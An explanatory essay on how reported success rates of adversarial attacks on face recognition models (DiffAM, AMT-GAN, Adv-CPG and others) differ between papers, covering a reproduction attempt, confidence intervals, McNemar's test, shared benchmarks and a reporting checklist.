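Two papers can test the same attack on the same dataset at the same nominal false match rate (FMR) and still report very different success rates. For example, *DiffAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists the success rates of AMT-GAN, the makeup tool, on CelebA-HQ as 35.1% on IR152, 77.0% on IRSE50, 16.6% on FaceNet and 50.7% on MobileFace. *Adv-CPG* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) lists 12.1%, 53.3%, 4.9% and 48.0% for the same four models. The rates differ by 15.3 percentage points on average and by 23.7 on IRSE50.

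### One attack in two tables

Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used AMT-GAN, Hu and colleagues' tool, as a baseline for tools of their own. The newer of those tools, Adv-CPG, generates a new portrait of the user from a photograph and a text prompt. Sun and colleagues' row for AMT-GAN matches Hu and colleagues' published row to two decimal places, so it is probably a reprint. Wang and colleagues' row must come from a different run.

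The other baselines help narrow down the cause. The table gives the mean success rate over the four recognisers on CelebA-HQ, calculated from each paper's results.

| Method | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Adv-Makeup | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| PGD | 25.8% | 45.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 29.8% | 50.8% |
| TI-DIM | 43.1% | 41.0% |
| AMT-GAN | 44.9% | 29.5% |
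| TIP-IM | 45.3% | 46.8% |
| CLIP2Protect | 61.6% | 61.2% |
| DiffAM | 75.8% | 75.6% |

Six of the nine rows agree to within 4.3 points on every recogniser. A different front end or threshold would probably have changed those rows too, so the larger differences in the other three rows, PGD, MI-FGSM and AMT-GAN, more likely come from how each team prepared the images for those attacks.

For PGD and MI-FGSM, a larger limit on the change to each pixel could explain the higher rates. Neither paper's main text states the limit, and the dodging tests described earlier showed that MI-FGSM is very sensitive to it. For AMT-GAN there is no such obvious explanation, and Parlayıcı and colleagues, who first pointed out the discrepancy, found none in either paper.

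The discrepancy changes the ranking. AMT-GAN beats MI-FGSM by 15 points in the first column and loses to it by 21 in the second. The discrepancy also rules out the common shortcut of comparing two tools through a baseline that both papers include. DiffAM's lead over AMT-GAN is 31 points in one paper and 46 in the other, although DiffAM's rate is almost the same in both.

### An attempt to reproduce DiffAM

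The success rates that Parlayıcı and colleagues got from DiffAM's released code fell far below the published ones on every recogniser.

| Recogniser | Published | New images, DiffAM's scoring code | New images, the team's scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 63.13% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| IRSE50 | 92.00% | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| FaceNet | 64.67% | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| MobileFace | 83.35% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| Mean | 75.79% | 30.8% | 31.6% |

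The two sets of scores agree to about one point, so the gap comes from how the images were generated. The team used DiffAM's released settings and left its files unedited, adding only a wrapper to make them run on current software. Every run produced all 100 images. The team discarded an earlier run that used 50 training photographs instead of 200. That change had cut the rate on IRSE50 from 53% to 25%, because the number of photographs also controls how long the attack trains. Repeating the full run on a second machine changed the rate on IRSE50 by only four points.

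One documented difference is the number of reference makeup pictures, of which Sun and colleagues used five. Matching that number for the one target tested closed only 15% of the gap and left 35.8 points unexplained.

The choice of makeup picture also affected the rates much more in the reproduction than in the original paper. Sun and colleagues report rates from 76.01% to 79.06% across five pictures, with a standard deviation of 1.04 points. In the reproduction, the rates ranged from 33.75% to 52.75%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. Some extra variation is expected because the two sets share only three pictures and the reproduction used a single target.

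A second documented difference is that Sun and colleagues divided 1,000 photographs among four targets, while the reproduction used the same 100 photographs for all four. Parlayıcı and colleagues consider the effect of this difference too small to explain the gap in results.

A third difference, which their account doesn't discuss, is in the fine-tuning settings. Sun and colleagues describe six epochs at an initial learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The released settings specify four iterations at 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the first three leave out the term that pulls the face towards the target. In one run on IRSE50, the success rate was 8%, 7% and 7% after the first three iterations and 49% after the fourth. If an iteration in the code is what the paper calls an epoch, and the first three epochs also omitted the term, the published images had three rounds of training towards the target instead of one. This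 could account for much of the gap, but finding out would require running the six-epoch version.

The reproduction therefore doesn't show that the published figure is wrong. Wang and colleagues' rates for DiffAM are within 2.4 points of the published ones on every recogniser, which is some evidence that the figure is right. But anyone who runs the downloaded code with its default settings is likely to get less than half the published rate, and could then report DiffAM as a weak baseline in good faith.

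### A new result beside older ones

Some papers compare a new result with figures from earlier work without repeating the earlier tests. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) presents a network that generates a patch to paste on to a photograph and can aim at a new target without further training. Its comparison table lists success rates of 26.7% for this patch, 4.7% for Adv-Hat (a pattern on a hat) and 9.1% for Adv-Glasses (a pattern on a pair of glasses). The table doesn't list a recogniser, dataset or threshold for any of the three.

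Based on other parts of the paper, the 26.7% appears to be the result for FaceNet on CelebA-HQ, which the text rounds to 27%. The older figures probably come from *Adv-Attribute* (2022), which gives 4.70% and 9.10% for the same two attacks against FaceNet on CelebA-HQ. Claudel and colleagues don't cite that paper, so this is an inference from the matching numbers.

If it is right, the recogniser and the dataset match, at least by name. The rest is unknown or different:

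- **Pairs.** The *Adv-Attribute* test used 1,000 pairs, made from 100 sources and ten targets. Claudel and colleagues don't state how many attempts they made.
- **Threshold.** Claudel and colleagues call their threshold "pre-defined" but give no value. The only related number in the paper, 0.3, is a setting used in training.
- **Access to the recogniser.** They don't make clear whether they trained the patch network on the same FaceNet model that they tested.
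- **Allowed change.** Their patch can go anywhere in the photograph, including over the face, while a hat or a pair of glasses covers a fixed area.

Access to the recogniser could account for the whole difference between two published results. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023), sticker attacks prepared on ArcFace succeeded 100% of the time on ArcFace, but only 18.7% on FaceNet and between 8.9% and 21.4% on all nine other recognisers. Patch size also matters. When Claudel and colleagues shrank their patch to a third of its size in a dodging test on pictures of pedestrians, search accuracy on a standard measure recovered from 0.3% to 60%.

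The eyeglass attack shows how much a result can vary between tests. Claudel and colleagues attribute an impersonation success rate of up to 75% to the original eyeglass study in their introduction, but they cite the same study for the 9.1% in their comparison table.

They write that the method's advantage is its single round of training rather than its success rate. But the comparison table suggests that their patch is three to six times as effective as its predecessors, which the evidence doesn't support. Checking this would require running all three attacks on the same pairs, with the same recogniser, threshold and patch area.

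### How much could be chance

Even when two tests match in every respect, their success rates will differ a little by chance. For a success rate r over N independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / N)

For 50 successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives 50% ± 9.8 points, or roughly 40% to 60%. With 1,000 attempts and the same success rate, the margin falls to 3.1 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. For no successes in 100 attempts, it gives a margin of zero, while an exact calculation gives an interval from 0% to 3.6%.

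Many published differences are smaller than these margins. In Wang and colleagues' results for IRSE50 on CelebA-HQ, DiffAM scores 89.66% and Adv-CPG 88.72%. With 1,000 photographs, each figure has a margin of about two points, so DiffAM's lead could easily be due to chance.

#### Two attacks on the same photographs

When two attacks start from the same photographs, McNemar's test compares them using only the photographs on which one succeeds and the other fails. Photographs that are easy or hard for both attacks don't help show which is better. Separate margins of error don't use the information that the photographs are the same.

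Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 photographs and attack B succeeds on 60 of the same 100. These totals could come from very different sets of individual results, such as the following two.

| Outcome | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 48 | 30 |
| Only A succeeds | 2 | 20 |
| Only B succeeds | 12 | 30 |
| Neither succeeds | 38 | 20 |

If the attacks were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a coin. In the first case there are 14 disagreements, and B wins 12 of them. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

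2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The three numbers in the brackets count the ways A can win none, one or two of the 14. A result this uneven would be unusual if the attacks were equally good, so it is reasonable evidence that B is better on photographs like these.

In the second case, B wins 30 of 50 disagreements. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.20, so the evidence is weak. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give about 0.16 in both cases and hide the difference between the cases.

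Readers can't run McNemar's test on two published percentages, because it requires the outcome for each photograph, or at least the two counts of disagreements. Parlayıcı and colleagues publish these counts for some of their comparisons. In one, the revised MI-FGSM succeeded and the original failed in 376 of 600 results, and the reverse never happened.

Readers can also make many comparisons from a large table. If someone makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good attacks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Parlayıcı and colleagues state that they did not correct for this.

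#### Photographs that share a target

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Photographs that share a target break this assumption.

In the DiffAM reproduction, success rates on IRSE50 differed widely among the four targets. Three of the rates were 2%, 49% and 64%, and the reported mean of 43.75%, over 400 altered photographs, implies that the fourth was 60%.

If the 400 results were independent, the margin of error would be 4.9 points. But they cover only four targets, so the margin is about 45 points when the result is used to estimate the rate for other targets.

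The same problem affects McNemar's test. If all 12 of B's wins in the first case came from photographs with one target, they would show little more than that B is better at impersonating that person. With four targets, a result in which one attack does better on every target isn't conclusive, because if the attacks were equally good, one or the other would still do this 12.5% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁴). With six targets, it would happen 3.1% of the time.

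*AdvFaces* (2019) reports this variation in a simple way. It repeats its impersonation test ten times, each time with a randomly chosen target, and gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten success rates.

### What shared benchmarks fixed

Most of these problems would disappear if every team used the same photographs, recognisers and attack limits. Two benchmarks from the early 2020s were meant to standardise all three.

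RobFR (2020) plots attack success against perturbation size, which is how much an attack may change the photograph. These curves let readers compare attacks at the same size, avoiding a misleading comparison between one attack at 12 brightness steps and another at 16. They also show whether an attack is better at every size or only at some. They are less useful for makeup tools and generated portraits, which have no single setting for the size of the change.

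*FACESEC* (2021) examines the attacker's knowledge and the type of attack. Its impersonation test on recognisers that compare pairs of photographs uses 100 randomly selected pairs from LFW. The test covers many combinations of surrogate and tested model, and four types of attack: PGD, eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks. When the surrogate and the tested model differed, the three wearable attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, while PGD succeeded much more often.

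With this layout, readers could have answered the question about the surrogate in Claudel and colleagues' comparison. Random pairs also spread the test over many targets. But 100 pairs are too few to tell weak attacks apart, since the confidence intervals for 5 and 10 successes overlap. The benchmark also scores each attack against the same picture of the target that the attacker used, rather than a different one.

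Neither benchmark has become the standard format for recent work. Sun and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Claudel and colleagues do not cite *FACESEC*. The first two teams report one success rate per method and recogniser, even for attacks with an adjustable pixel limit. The field instead settled on the four recognisers and thresholds that came with AMT-GAN's code. This gave later papers a shared set of models but did not standardise the front end, the attack settings or the choice of targets.

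### A procedure for comparing two results

The checks below start with mismatches that make a comparison meaningless and end with those a reader may be able to correct with simple arithmetic.

1. **Do both figures count the same event?** Read the formula or the success condition, since the name of the measure may not settle it.
2. **Are the photographs and targets the same?** Two random samples from CelebA-HQ may be similar enough, but two sets of four targets may not be. Check too whether the score uses a fresh picture of the target, as Sun and colleagues' does. For a search, the gallery and the number of allowed targets also have to match.
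3. **Is the front end the same?** Look for the detector, the alignment and the resizing, and for how the code scales pixel values before they enter the network. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that this last choice alone moved the result on a single recogniser by up to 25 points, although most of the effect disappeared in the average over four.
4. **Is the measured FMR the same?** Identical thresholds aren't enough if the front ends differ. When a paper doesn't report the FMR, the success rate of unaltered photographs is a rough substitute.
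5. **Did the attacks have the same surrogates and the same freedom to change the image?** Compare pixel limits where they exist. For makeup tools, a similarity measure such as SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, gives some indication. Adv-Makeup has an SSIM of 0.985, against 0.886 for DiffAM, so its low success rate comes with a much smaller change to the photograph.
6. **Are the averages the same?** Recalculate them where possible. Wang and colleagues print an average of 69.20% for DFPP, another makeup tool, but the eight rates in its row average 65.20%.

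If all six checks pass, the reader still needs to establish whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If one fails, the reader needs to work out which attack the mismatch favours. A mismatch that favours the losing attack strengthens the evidence that the other attack is better. When mismatches favour different attacks, the results usually can't be compared.

TIP-IM's results on LFW are an example of the second kind. Yang and colleagues originally reported a Rank-1-T of 69.8% on MobileFace, with ArcFace as the surrogate. Wang and colleagues report 31.8%, also on LFW and MobileFace.

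| Check | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Any of ten targets ranks first | One target ranks first |
| Gallery | About 10,000 images, with several of each source | 500 people, with one image each |
| Front end | Aligned crop | Not documented |
| Measured FMR | Not needed for a rank | Not needed for a rank |
| Surrogates | ArcFace | IR152, IRSE50 and FaceNet |
| Pixel limit | 12 brightness steps | Not stated |

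Using only one target should lower Wang and colleagues' figure, but their smaller gallery should raise it, and using three surrogates probably does too. The effect of the front end and the pixel limit is unknown. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that either team made a mistake or that TIP-IM has become less effective.

### What rescoring can repair

Some mismatches disappear when someone scores the existing images again, while others require new images. It depends on what the original team saved.

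| Available material | Mismatches it can repair |
|---|---|
| Published percentages | Different weights in an average |
| The similarity for every pair | Thresholds, excluded pairs, results for each target, and paired tests |
| The finished image files | All of the above, plus front ends, detectors, tested recognisers, galleries and pictures of the target |
| Only the code and settings, for a new run | All of the above, plus surrogates, pixel limits, source photographs, targets and reference makeup |

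Two papers may set their thresholds too low by different amounts. Anyone with the saved similarities can correct this in minutes by rescoring. But if one paper allowed 12 brightness steps and the other 16, rescoring won't make their results comparable.

Rescoring existing files on a different front end measures how those files perform there, but the attack may do much better if it is prepared for that front end. MI-FGSM's dodging rate on aligned crops was 24.4% when the images were prepared on whole photographs and 74.6% when Parlayıcı and colleagues included aligned crops in the preparation. Both figures are valid, but the second measures a new attack rather than the existing files.

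A recogniser added at the rescoring stage must not have been one of the surrogates, or the result will mix white-box and black-box tests.

Measuring the difference between each altered photograph and its original before rescoring can reveal mismatched pairs. In the DiffAM reproduction, Parlayıcı and colleagues found an average difference of 60 brightness steps, which was far too large. They had saved the originals and the altered photographs in different orders, so the code was comparing pictures of different people. After they fixed this, the average was between 17 and 18.

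The same check can reveal that the original images were resized with the wrong method. In another of the team's datasets, the largest change to any pixel was 16 steps, as intended, when the team shrank the originals with the method the attack had used, but it appeared to be 53 with a different method.

### A short reporting template

Readers can carry out all six checks if a paper states the following items. The entries describe an invented impersonation test on one recogniser.

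| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Success condition | Cosine similarity to a fresh picture of the target exceeds the threshold |
| Photographs and targets | 1,000 sources from CelebA-HQ and 50 targets, with 20 sources for each target; list of files published |
| Front end | RetinaFace run on the altered photograph, five-landmark alignment, 112 × 112 pixels, pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1 |
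| Threshold and measured FMR | 0.19, with an FMR of 1.0% on 500 other people |
| Tested recogniser | IR152, with the source of the downloaded copy |
| Surrogates | IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace |
| Allowed change | At most 16 of 255 brightness steps per pixel |
| Attack settings | Number of iterations, step size, random seed and code version |
| Success rate | 41.0%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 47% that allows for shared targets |
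| Unaltered photographs | 1.1% |
| Missed detections | 3, counted as failures |
| Comparison with the baseline attack | 36.0% on the same photographs; only the new attack succeeded on 110, and only the baseline on 60 |
| Averages | None; separate results for each recogniser and target |
| Saved material | Finished images without further compression, and the similarity for every pair |
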